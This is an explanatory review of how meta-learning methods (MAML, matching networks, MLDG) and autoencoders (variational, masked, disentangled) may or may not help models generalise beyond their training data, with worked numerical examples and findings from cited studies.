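# Meta-learning and autoencoders as routes to generalisation beyond the training data

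## What counts as generalising beyond the training data

Machine learning fits a model to examples so that it also gives correct answers on new inputs. Training a photo classifier, for example, means adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until its answers match the labels on thousands of pictures. The classifier is then used on pictures that nobody has labelled. The usual method, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or ordinary training for short, pools all the training data and minimises the average error. It works well when new inputs resemble the training data, but often badly when they don't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a medical model that moves from one hospital to another, where the task is the same but the data are different.

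Meta-learning and autoencoders are two long-standing proposals for improving generalisation beyond the training data. Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks instead of one large one, so that it gets better at learning a new task from a few examples. Each practice task, or episode, contains an example set, which is a few inputs with their correct answers, and some queries that the model must answer using that set. In one episode the model might have to tell apart five letters of an unfamiliar alphabet, and in the next, five letters from another. The episodes come from a task distribution, which is the collection of practice tasks and how often each one occurs. Researchers hope that the skill carries over to tasks the model never practised.

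An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input, such as an image of several thousand pixels, into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that code. The code is too short to store every pixel, so a good one has to exploit regularities in the data. If one number in the code came to represent an object's size and another its colour, a model using the code might handle a combination of size and colour that was absent from its training data.

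Whether either approach delivers depends heavily on what "new" means, and researchers use the word for quite different things.

### Four kinds of test

Training examples are drawn from the training distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and correct answer. Its support is the region where data can occur. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a distribution other than the training distribution.

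Being out-of-distribution (OOD) is a weak condition. If a training set has nine hearts to every square and the test set has nine squares to every heart, the test is OOD even though every picture in it could have appeared in training. A test on triangles is different because triangles lie outside the support of the training distribution. More training data of the same sort can help with the rare squares but will never include a triangle. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that, for agents that learn by trial and error, the OOD label doesn't specify whether the starting state, the observations, the dynamics or the rewards changed. It is therefore useful to state the change each time, and four kinds of test cover most of the research.

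A test of *new combinations* pairs familiar properties in unfamiliar ways. Properties that can vary independently, such as size, colour or position, are called factors of variation. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) gives the example of training images that show small hearts and large squares, and test images that show large hearts and small squares. The model has seen both shapes and both sizes, but never in those pairings. Papers usually call this kind of generalisation compositional generalisation.

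A test of *new values* sets some factor outside the range seen in training. For example, a model trained on small and medium hearts is tested on large ones. This is extrapolation in the strict sense. Training on small and large hearts and testing on medium ones is a milder case, which Schott and colleagues score separately as interpolation.

In a *new domain*, the task stays the same but the data come from a different source or in a different style, such as sketches instead of photographs. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog on grass in training and a dog in a raincoat against a dark background at test time. We have a complete list of what changed for the images of hearts and squares, but not for photographs and sketches, so it is often hard to tell whether a new domain recombines familiar features or contains something absent from the training data.

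A *new task* changes the function that the model has to learn, and the model usually gets a few examples to learn it from. A model that has practised naming shapes might now have to sort them by size. The kinds can overlap, as in the cannon example from *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026). The gunner has logged test shots at launch speeds from 30 to 60, but hitting the castle requires a shot at 65. Each speed has its own trajectory and so counts as its own task. The shot at 65 is therefore both a new task and a new value of the parameter that defines the tasks.

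### Why the data alone cannot settle the answer

Suppose every training input lies between 0 and 1, and every correct answer equals the input. Two candidate rules are

- y = x
- y = x + 5·max(0, x − 1)

The second term of the second rule is zero up to x = 1, so the two rules agree on every training example. At x = 2 they give 2 and 7. More examples between 0 and 1, however many, would not help a learner choose between them. No learner can be right in both cases, though one that answered 4.5 would be off by only 2.5 in either. The second rule is also an ordinary function for a neural network to represent, because max(0, ·) is a standard building block and a network with three such units can represent either rule exactly.

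Zhao proves the general case with a similar argument. Suppose the test data sometimes fall in a region that the training data never reach. Two labelling rules can then agree everywhere else and give opposite labels inside that region. The training data are the same under both rules, so a learner given only those data must return the same model for both. Inside the region, that model is wrong under at least one of the rules. Therefore, no method can guarantee a low error without some assumption that links the region to the one the training data cover.

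Every learning method includes an assumption about how the function continues beyond the data, whether or not its user chose one. The predictions of tree ensembles, which average many decision trees, stay constant beyond the data, while those of some other methods continue in a straight line (*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, 2024). Similarly, *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that the output of a network with one input and S-shaped units (sigmoid or tanh) approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training interval. In the example above, a tree ensemble would predict about 1 at x = 2 and a straight line would predict 2. If the true value is 7, both are badly off, and the user could not have known this from the training data.

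### With and without examples of the new situation

One labelled example at x = 1.5 is enough to tell the two rules apart, because they give 1.5 and 4 there. Real problems have far more than two candidate rules, so a few examples can identify the right one only if something has already narrowed the candidates, which is what meta-learning is supposed to do.

A claim that a method "generalises" can thus mean that it predicts with no data from the new situation, or that it adapts using a few labelled examples from it. These are different achievements. Tamang and colleagues sort methods by the data they may use from the new situation: labelled data in transfer learning, unlabelled inputs in domain adaptation, and none in domain generalisation. Unlabelled inputs, the middle case, allow a method to measure how the inputs have shifted. They would not help in the two-rule example, because a learner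 that knows inputs near 2 occur still cannot tell whether the answer there is 2 or 7.

The cannon paper achieves both. If the gunner knows that the new speed is 65, Ousherovitch and Wang's method starts from the logged shot at 60 and applies a correction for "5 faster" that it learned by comparing logged shots, so it needs no shot at 65. When the parameter behind a task is hidden, the method first has to infer it from labelled examples of the new task, perhaps fewer than ten. This is adaptation, which is useful but requires someone to collect those examples.

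A task can be new to a meta-learning model without being out-of-distribution. MAML, a well-known meta-learning method, looks for starting weights that need only a little further training for a new task. Ousherovitch and Wang note that it assumes the new task resembles the training tasks. A new task from the same distribution is new to the model in much the same way that an unseen photograph is new to an ordinary classifier.

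### Three measures of error

The usual score for classification is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It needs to be compared with the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10 percent with ten equally common classes.

For numerical answers, many papers report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error and has the same units as the quantity being predicted. Large errors count for more than they would in a plain average. For example, errors of 1 and 7 have an average of 4 and an RMSE of 5. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) uses RMSE in a clean test of new values. The model learns y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, with a little noise, from inputs between 0 and 1, and is then tested on inputs between 1.3 and 2.0, where the true answers range from 7.8 to 12. A method that can only average its training answers will never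 predict much above 6, so its RMSE has to be large.

R², the coefficient of determination, removes the units:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that does no better than always guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit.

R² scores from out-of-distribution tests can be hard to compare across papers, because papers divide the mean squared error by different variances. Suppose objects come in sizes 1 to 6, the test uses only sizes 5 and 6, and a model always answers 3.5, the mean of all six. Its mean squared error is 4.25. Schott and colleagues divide by the variance over the full dataset, which would be about 2.9 and would give an R² of about −0.46. Dividing by the variance of the test values alone, which is 0.25, would give −16 for the same answers. Schott and colleagues also plot negative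 scores as 0, so a bar at zero in their charts can represent a model that does worse than guessing.

### The dispute over the word "extrapolation"

For a model with one input, extrapolation means predicting outside the range of the training data. A common definition for models with thousands of inputs uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex set that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. It consists of every weighted average of the points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Under this definition, a model interpolates when the test point lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside.

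Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions practically every test point lies outside the convex hull of the training data. A point is outside the hull if it lies further out in any one direction than every training point, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has a great many directions. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and almost surely outside if there are fewer. For d = 100 that threshold is about 11 trillion points. The theorem describes a limit, so the figure is only a rough guide, but no image collection is close to that size.

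Real images behave the same way, and so do the features that a trained network computes from them. Balestriero and colleagues randomly picked some of the 512 output features of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. With 10 features, 90 percent of the ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. That share fell to 26 percent with 20 features and 1 percent with 30.

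Good classifiers get most of the test images right even though nearly all of them lie outside the convex hull of the training data, so hull membership cannot be what separates easy images from hard ones. Balestriero and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call for better definitions of extrapolation. They do not compare errors inside and outside the hull, but they hardly need to for their purpose. The paper's title is not evidence that networks cope with unfamiliar data, because the test images came from standard test sets and were of the same kind as the training images.

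The hull also fits the four kinds of test poorly. Shape can be coded as 0 for a heart and 1 for a square, and size as 0 for small and 1 for large. If the training data contain only small hearts, at (0, 0), and large squares, at (1, 1), their hull is the line between those points. A large heart, at (0, 1), is outside that hull, although both of its properties appeared in training. But a medium heart is inside the hull of small and large hearts, even if no medium object appeared in training.

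The rival view is that one should measure distance in the representation the network has learned. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric result but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. A point halfway along a bent wire lies between its neighbours on the wire, but not on the straight line that joins them. To straighten such curves in the data, Bonnasse-Gahot trained classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, then fitted an autoencoder to the activity of each classifier's last hidden layer, which had 128 units. A latent code of 8 numbers, sometimes only 4, kept enough information for the classifier to perform as well as before, and in codes that short nearly every test image lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

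Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that compression can make points appear to lie inside a hull when they don't. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. In the resulting pictures, many corners seemed to lie inside. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on classification accuracy is a reasonable safeguard, since it shows that the short code kept the information the classifier needed. The more useful result came from codes of 16 numbers, where about half of the test images fell outside the hull, so images inside and outside it could be compared. Hull membership did not reliably predict the classifiers' mistakes, but distance to the nearest training example predicted them well, except for some distance measures on the weakest classifiers.

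These were again ordinary test images. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, tried the idea on out-of-distribution data. For example, they removed every compound containing a given element, trained models to predict the formation energy of the remaining compounds, and tested them on the removed ones. Of the magnesium compounds, 76 percent still fell in regions of the model's representation that other compounds covered well, and the predictions there were good. Of the oxygen compounds, 87 percent fell outside such regions, with an R² close to 0. Only the oxygen test was hard, although the model had seen neither element in training. The link between coverage and accuracy is statistical, however, and Li and colleagues found some large errors in well-covered regions too. They also measured coverage after flattening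 the representation to two dimensions, which leaves the measurement open to the objection about the cube.

Distance has a clear advantage over looser usage because we can compute it before knowing the right answer. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, counts a case as interpolation only once the prediction has proved accurate. That makes the familiar saying that networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly true by definition.

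The weakness of the distance measure is that it relies on a representation learned from the training data. A network trained on small hearts and large squares, for example, could learn to tell the shapes apart by size alone, which works perfectly in training. It would then place a large heart close to many training squares and call it a square, and the picture would not count as unusual by the distance measure.

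## How meta-learning prepares a model for new tasks

Meta-learning tries to narrow the candidate functions for a new task in advance, through practice on other tasks. As Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues explain in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), it consists of two nested loops. The inner loop learns a single task from its example set. The outer loop goes through many tasks and adjusts how the inner loop learns. If ω stands for whatever the outer loop can adjust, the goal is to find the ω that minimises

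average of L(T; ω) over tasks T from p(T)

In this formula, p(T) is the task distribution and L(T; ω) is the loss (a measure of error) on task T after the inner loop has learned it. The loss is usually calculated on the task's queries, because a model could do well on the example set just by memorising it.

### MAML learns a starting point

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L(θ), is the direction in which a change to the weights θ raises the loss fastest, so training repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. Training normally begins from random weights and needs many examples. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed MAML, which learns the starting weights instead. Each round goes as follows:

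1. Draw a few tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task i, take one gradient step from the shared start θ, using the example set: θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights θ′ᵢ on the task's queries.
4. Move the shared start so that these losses fall: θ ← θ − β∇Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

Here α and β are step sizes, and the gradient in step 4 is with respect to the starting weights θ. The algorithm then discards the adapted weights and begins the next round from the new θ. At test time, the user runs step 2 on the new task one or more times, starting from the final θ.

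Suppose the model is a single number θ. Each task is a target number a, with loss (θ − a)². The gradient is 2(θ − a), so a step of size 0.25 moves θ exactly halfway to a. If the practice tasks are 1 and 3, the best start is θ = 2. One step then moves θ to 1.5 or 2.5, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.25 in either case.

Now suppose that the new task is 10:

| Steps taken | θ | Loss on task 10 |
|---|---|---|
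| 0 | 2 | 64 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 0.25 |

The model needs four steps to get as close to task 10 as it gets to task 1 or 3 in one step. MAML provided the starting weights, and the rest of the adaptation had to come from data from the new task. The example also makes adaptation easier than it would be in practice, because every step uses the exact loss for task 10. With a real task, a few training examples give only a rough estimate of the loss, and errors in that estimate matter more the further the weights have to move.

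MAML and ordinary training give different results when some tasks are easier to learn than others. With the original losses for tasks 1 and 3, both end at θ = 2. If we double the loss for task 3, to 2(θ − 3)², one gradient step with a step size of 0.25 reaches θ = 3 from any starting point. Ordinary training gives task 3 double weight and ends at about 2.33. MAML ends at 1, where task 1 needs no step and one step still solves task 3. Compared with 2.33, this starting point has a higher total loss before adaptation but a lower one afterwards.

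Finn and colleagues illustrate MAML with sine waves. Each task is a wave with a different amplitude (0.1 to 5) and horizontal shift, and the model gets a handful of points from it. Ordinary training on all the waves together works badly, because different waves have different outputs for the same input. After training with MAML, five points were enough for a good fit. Even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, the model predicted a sensible wave in the other half. It could predict outside the range of its examples because it had trained only on sine waves, over the full input range. The test waves came from the same ranges of amplitude and shift as the training waves, so the tasks were new but not out-of-distribution.

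Step 4 takes a lot of computation because it requires the gradient of an expression that itself contains a gradient. In the original number example, moving the start by 1 moves the adapted value by only 0.5, so the exact outer gradient is half the gradient at θ′. A simpler version reduces the computation by leaving out such corrections and using the gradient at θ′ directly. On tasks with five classes of small photographs and five examples of each, Finn and colleagues measured an accuracy of 63.15 percent for the simpler version and 63.11 percent for the full one.

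They describe the result as a model that is easy to fine-tune, meaning that it will perform well on a new task after a few gradient steps on a little data from that task. This claim is about adaptation to tasks from the task distribution p(T).

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies meta-learning to language models with up to 3 billion weights. While such a model reads a long text, it keeps training to predict each next word or word fragment, which stores what it has read in its weights. The outer loop treats every training text as a test text and adjusts the starting weights so that the loss is low after these updates. In a small trial, the researchers removed the attention layers, which let a language model look back at earlier words. Training at test time barely helped this reduced model when it began from ordinary starting weights,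 but from meta-learned ones it did almost as well as a model with full attention. The updates at test time followed the same rule in both cases, so the gain came from the meta-learned starting weights. However, the trial measured how well a model uses what it has just read, not how well it copes with unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Matching networks and in-context learners read the examples

An alternative is to keep the weights fixed at test time and give the model the example set as part of its input. The model then computes y = f(x, S), where S is the example set, instead of the usual y = f(x), so changing the examples changes how the model maps x to y without further training.

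Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, built an early version for images. Their matching network compares the query x with every example xᵢ and takes a weighted vote of the labels yᵢ:

y = Σ a(x, xᵢ) yᵢ

To compute the weights a(x, xᵢ), a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity. The softmax function then converts the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. If the query has a similarity of 0.9 to an example of one letter and 0.1 to an example of another, the two examples have weights of about 0.69 and 0.31.

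The outer loop trains the network to turn images into numbers so that the vote gives the correct label. In every episode, Vinyals and colleagues pick a few classes, draw an example set and some queries from them, and adjust the network to make the queries' correct labels more probable. They hold that training conditions must match test conditions, so if a network will be tested with one example per class, they train it that way too. They claim that the trained network gives "sensible test labels for unobserved classes without any changes to the network".

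A weighted vote suits class labels, but a weighted average of numerical answers can't fall outside the range of the examples. Suppose the task is y = 10x and the example set has inputs 1, 2 and 3, with answers 10, 20 and 30. For a query at x = 5, the weighted average can't exceed 30, although the right answer is 50. Hospedales and colleagues describe a design that avoids this limit, in which a network takes the example set as input and outputs the coefficients of a linear formula for making predictions. In this case the network would output a slope of 10, and the formula would give 50.

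However, a curve that flattens after x = 3 would also fit the three examples. The network continues the line because all its practice tasks were lines. In meta-learning, assumptions about what happens beyond the data thus come in large part from the task distribution. This is an advantage if the practice tasks are well chosen, since nobody has to write the assumptions down as a formula.

Large language models also compute f(x, S) when a user puts a few worked examples into the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls this in-context learning and presents it as the inner loop of meta-learning. The inner loop takes place entirely in the forward pass, the computation from input to output, and the outer loop is the model's training on a huge collection of text. According to the paper, the model acquires a broad set of skills during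 training and uses them later "to rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task". Adapting to a task is quite different from recognising it, since a model that recognises a translation exercise from three examples has not learned from them how to translate. It is also hard to tell which tasks the model has practised, because nobody designed the episodes in ordinary text.

Researchers can also design the episodes for such models. One such method, meta-learning for compositionality, joins the examples and the query into a single input string, as Goodale and Mascarenhas explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026).

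### MLDG practises moving to a new domain

MAML and matching networks both need labelled examples of the new task, but a classifier that has to move from photographs to sketches may have no labelled sketches to learn from. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) adapted MAML to this situation in *Learning to Generalize*, calling their method meta-learning domain generalisation (MLDG). The task stays the same throughout, and the outer loop trains the model on simulated changes of domain.

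Suppose that the training data consist of photographs, paintings and cartoons. In each round, MLDG splits them into practice-training domains, say photographs and paintings, and practice-test domains, here cartoons. Let F be the loss on the practice-training domains and G the loss on the practice-test domains. MLDG minimises

F(θ) + βG(θ − α∇F(θ))

The expression inside G is the model after one gradient step on photographs and paintings. The objective is therefore low when the weights do well on these practice-training domains and a step that improves them there also leads to a low loss on cartoons. The number β sets how much the practice test counts. After training, the user applies the model to sketches without further gradient steps.

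A first-order expansion shows what the objective rewards. For a small step, the change in G is roughly its slope multiplied by the distance moved:

G(θ − α∇F(θ)) ≈ G(θ) − α ∇F(θ)·∇G(θ)

The full objective is then approximately

F(θ) + βG(θ) − αβ ∇F(θ)·∇G(θ)

The dot in the last term is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. Because of the minus sign, minimising the objective favours weights at which the gradients align.

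The number example also applies here, with F = (θ − 1)², G = (θ − 3)² and a step size of 0.1. At θ = 0 the gradients are −2 and −6, so both losses fall as θ rises. A step on F moves θ to 0.2 and lowers G from 9 to 7.84, close to the 7.8 that the approximation gives. At θ = 2 the gradients are 2 and −2, so a step on F moves θ to 1.8 and raises G from 1 to 1.44. With a single weight, any small step that lowers one domain's loss raises the other's whenever θ is between 1 and 3. A network with millions of weights has far more directions to move in, and some of them may lower the loss on every domain.

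Setting α to zero removes the practice step and leaves a plain sum of losses. Li and colleagues found that this version did about as well as ordinary training on their image test, which suggests that any benefit comes from the practice step. They also created nine artificial two-class problems whose boundaries were curved variations on the same diagonal line, and trained on eight of them. Ordinary training fitted a curve at one end of the boundary, while MLDG produced a nearly straight line. They claim that the procedure "trains models with good generalization ability to novel domains".

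Agreement between gradients does not guarantee this. If size predicted shape in every training domain, as with the small hearts and large squares of the previous section, the gradients could all point towards using size. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices*. They show that infinitely many ways of updating the weights reward agreement, and argue that the weights should also lie near the centre of the points that are best for each training domain alone. They concede that a good balance among the training domains may still be wrong for the new one.

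### The problem returns one level up

Ordinary training relies on new examples coming from the same distribution as the training examples, and meta-learning usually relies on the same being true of tasks. *Global Convergence and Generalization Bound of Gradient-Based Meta-Learning with Deep Neural Nets* (2020), for example, proves its guarantee under the assumption that training and test tasks are drawn independently from one task distribution. The objection is that this only moves the original problem up a level, because a task from outside the task distribution poses the same difficulty as an input from outside the training distribution. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on how neural networks combine familiar parts, makes a similar point about in-context learning, where a problem can be new to the inner loop but already covered by the outer loop's training.

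*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) develops the objection. One difficulty is that real situations are often not independent draws. For example, the recommendations a service makes today affect how its users behave tomorrow. Another is the small number of practice situations. An image classifier may learn from millions of pictures, but a study might have data from only two hospitals. Data from enough independently chosen hospitals would eventually show what stays constant across them, but with only two, the answer depends mostly on what the method assumes.

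MAML relies on one starting point being a few steps from a good solution for every task. This fails in a case from the thesis where the relation between one of the inputs and the answer changes from one situation to the next. MAML's starting point sets this relation between the values seen in training, far from its value at test time, as in the number example with practice tasks 1 and 3 and a test at 10. A better solution would ignore the unstable input and use one whose relation to the answer stays fixed, but searching for a good common starting point doesn't reveal which input that is.

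Vinyals and colleagues found that the advantage of episodic practice disappeared when the kind of task changed. They first removed 118 randomly chosen classes from the ImageNet training data and tested on those, with five classes per task and one example of each. Matching networks reached 93.2 percent accuracy, against 87.6 percent for a baseline that compared images using the features of an ordinary classifier. When the researchers instead removed all 118 dog classes and tested on dogs, matching networks scored 58.8 percent, slightly below the baseline's 59.8. They suggest this happened because the practice tasks mixed unrelated classes, whereas every test task required telling similar breeds apart. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results.

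Researchers also test meta-learning on unfamiliar tasks. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) point out in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* that most image benchmarks build the test tasks from classes absent from the training tasks, so the two sets of tasks come from different distributions. (For agents that learn by trial and error, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats a changed test environment as the typical case.) These tests don't match the theory, which assumes a single distribution, and the choice of setting affects which method looks best. Setlur and colleagues compared prototypical networks, a relative of matching networks, with a method that fits a classical classifier to each example set. Prototypical networks scored higher on shoe-sorting tasks from a single distribution (86.6 percent against 85.1) but lower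 on a standard benchmark with new classes (76.2 percent against 77.7). The gaps are small, but a ranking from one setting evidently can't be relied on in the other.

The number of practice tasks can also give a false impression of variety. The same benchmark has 64 training classes, which can be arranged into about 900 million ordered sets of five, but all of these sets draw on only those 64 kinds of object.

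Some changes of task cause little trouble. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports on image networks trained to decide whether two shapes were the same. The tasks differed in the type of shape, and the researchers left one type out of training each time. On the missing type, networks trained with MAML consistently beat the 50 percent expected from guessing. The relation was the same in every task, and the networks had already practised with different types of shape, so the held-out task was another change of the same kind.

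### Building extrapolation into the practice tasks

This suggests a reply to the objection. Researchers choose the task distribution, so they can include practice tasks that require extrapolation. MLDG already does this for domains. In *Domain generalization through meta-learning*, Gholamzadeh Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024) describe the general principle of such methods as simulating a change of domain in each episode, which pushes the model towards features that remain useful after the change. Vinyals and colleagues follow the same logic when they propose practising on sets of similar classes to address the dog problem.

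Noda, Wakiuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Extrapolative Predictions of Material Properties through Learning to Learn*, apply meta-learning to numerical prediction. They train a model y = f(x, S) on episodes in which the query x often lies outside the range of materials covered by the example set S. For instance, the query might be a cellulose derivative and the example set ordinary plastics. A single dataset yields many such episodes. They extract something extra from the data because ordinary training never makes the model use one part of the data to predict another.

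How much this helps depends on how closely the practised jumps resemble the one the model will face. The previous section described two rules that agree between 0 and 1, the straight line y = x and a line that bends upwards at x = 1. With data only from that range, one could build practice episodes with examples below 0.5 and queries above it. The line continues straight in every episode, so a model would learn to continue lines and would predict y = 2 at x = 2. That prediction is right only if the straight line is the true rule, and the model can't learn which rule is true from the episodes because they are the same under both.

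Practice on other functions, some of which bend, could teach the model that bends occur, but examples from below x = 1 would still not show whether this function has one. Gholamzadeh Khoee and colleagues say that success depends on the practice tasks being diverse enough and the new domain not differing too much from the training domains. Noda and colleagues say their own method improves extrapolative performance but "does not gain fundamental extrapolation capability".

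## How autoencoders are meant to help with new data

Unlike meta-learning, which relies on practice tasks, autoencoders change how the data are described, usually without labels. The hope is that an unfamiliar input, such as a large heart, will be a combination of familiar properties when described in the right terms.

If E is the encoder and D the decoder, the latent code of an input x is z = E(x), and training minimises the average, over the training data, of

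‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the input and its rebuilt version. The short code stops the network from simply copying its input, which would bring the error to zero without the network learning anything useful.

### An example with one latent number

Suppose the training data are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A linear autoencoder can store each point as the single number z = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and rebuild it as (z, z), with no error on any of the three. Now consider two test points:

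- (10, 10) has the code 10 and comes back as (10, 10), so the error is 0.
- (3, 1) has the code 2 and comes back as (2, 2), so the error is 1² + 1² = 2.

The point (10, 10) is much further from the training data than (3, 1), but only (3, 1) causes an error. The autoencoder has learned that the two numbers are equal. It extends this pattern to numbers of any size and can't represent a point that breaks it.

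In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove more generally that a fully trained linear autoencoder learns a flat surface through the data (here a line) and reconstructs every point on that surface exactly, however far the point is from the training data.

A nonlinear network has no such guarantee, even along the line. If we keep the encoder but let the decoder output z − max(0, z − 3) for both coordinates, the three training points still come back perfectly, but (10, 10) comes back as (3, 3), with an error of 98. We can't choose between the two decoders using the training data alone, just as we couldn't choose between the straight rule and the bent one.

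How well an autoencoder reconstructs points outside its training data depends heavily on the type of unit in the network. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional data. With units of the form max(0, ·), reconstruction stayed nearly perfect well outside the data in some directions. They attribute this to the fact that no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network behaves like a linear one. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched exactly. With sigmoid units, which flatten out, good reconstruction for a single cluster of points ended roughly where the data did.

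### Variants and the pressure they put on the code

A *denoising autoencoder* receives a damaged copy x̃ of each input and has to rebuild the original, so the loss becomes ‖x − D(E(x̃))‖². The code has to leave out the damage and rely on how the parts of an input are related. If (3, 1) is a damaged version of (2, 2), the right output is now (2, 2). This should help on new data that differ from the training data by similar damage, such as blur or dust on the lens. But if the difference between x₁ and x₂ is meaningful in the new data, the denoiser removes information that a predictor needs.

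A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) makes the code random. For each latent number, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The loss has two parts:

reconstruction error + KL

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For one latent number it equals

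½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, but then the latent number carries no information. A precise value far from zero, such as μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, gives a penalty of about 3.8. The randomness forces nearby codes to decode to similar inputs, and the penalty crowds the codes around zero so that few gaps remain. The decoder should then produce sensible results for codes that lie between those of the training examples. This reasoning doesn't cover an object far larger than any in training, because its code might lie well outside the crowded region.

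The *β-VAE* multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. This increases the penalty on information in the code, which encourages the encoder to use few latent numbers. The latent numbers are also independent of one another in the reference distribution. Researchers expected the combined pressure to put each factor of variation into its own latent number, giving a disentangled representation. An unfamiliar pairing of size and colour should then not make the model perform worse. The larger penalty also makes reconstruction less accurate. Experiments on images whose factors are known can test whether the factors really separate.

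A *masked autoencoder* divides an image into small square patches and hides most of them. The encoder processes only the visible patches, the decoder fills in the rest, and the loss is the average squared error on the hidden pixels. The code doesn't need to be short, because the missing information makes the task hard. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, point out that a model can fill in a single hidden patch by copying from its neighbours, "without genuine visual understanding". They therefore hide larger blocks, but very large blocks make the content unpredictable and the results worse. In one of their examples, the model fills in a person's reflection. To do that, the code has to capture something about objects and mirrors, which should also be useful for pictures unlike those in training.

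Sparse autoencoders have many latent numbers but let only a few be active at once. Researchers now use them mainly to study large pretrained models.

### From compression to generalisation

The case for autoencoders as a route to new data has three premises:

1. The data come from a small number of factors of variation.
2. Compressing the data recovers those factors.
3. A predictor that reads the factors, instead of the raw data, keeps working in new situations.

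Computer-generated shapes are produced from a few factors by construction, but it is less clear that photographs are. Even when a few factors do produce the data, an image may not determine them. For example, it doesn't show the colour of an object completely hidden behind another. A more serious problem is that the factors that matter in the new situation may not have varied in training. The difference x₁ − x₂ was zero in all three training points, so recording it would not have helped the encoder reconstruct them, but this difference is what sets (3, 1) apart. Similarly, if an autoencoder is trained only on scans from one hospital, recording how that hospital's scanner differs from others does not help it reconstruct those scans.

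The weakest premise is that compression recovers the factors. Suppose every picture depends on a size s and a colour c, and the code stores s + c and s − c. The decoder can work out both factors from these, so reconstruction is perfect, but neither stored number corresponds to a single factor. Without further assumptions, even unlimited unlabelled data cannot determine which code is right.

Compression can also merge factors. If all hearts in the training data are small and all squares are large, one latent number is enough to describe both shape and size, and a tight limit on the code encourages the autoencoder to use only one. The code then has no value that describes a large heart, just as it has none for (3, 1).

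Even a code that contains exactly the true factors does not solve the earlier problem of choosing between rules that agree on all the training data. It makes the choice easier, because there are fewer inputs and a simple rule is more likely to fit. But something else has to supply the rule, and some methods use meta-learning for this.

The argument also depends on the encoder reading the factors correctly from a new input. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) tested this on photorealistic computer-generated scenes, each showing one or two animals, from 32 kinds, on one of 10 backgrounds. Some pairings of animal and background never occurred in training. They trained a VAE whose code had separate slots for the animals and the background, then trained a simple linear classifier to name the contents of the slots. The classifier got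 every label in a scene right 99.9 percent of the time on familiar pairings, but 7.9 percent of the time on new ones.

The decoder performed much better. Brady and colleagues shuffled slots between training scenes, used the decoder to generate images of the new combinations, and trained the encoder to recover the slots from those images. Accuracy on the new pairings rose to 83.4 percent without any additional real images.

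They also offer an explanation for the difference. A decoder can follow the simple rule that slots contribute to the picture with little interaction, and this rule applies equally to combinations that never occurred in the training data. They prove that an encoder has no equally simple rule, because the right constraint depends on what the unseen images look like.

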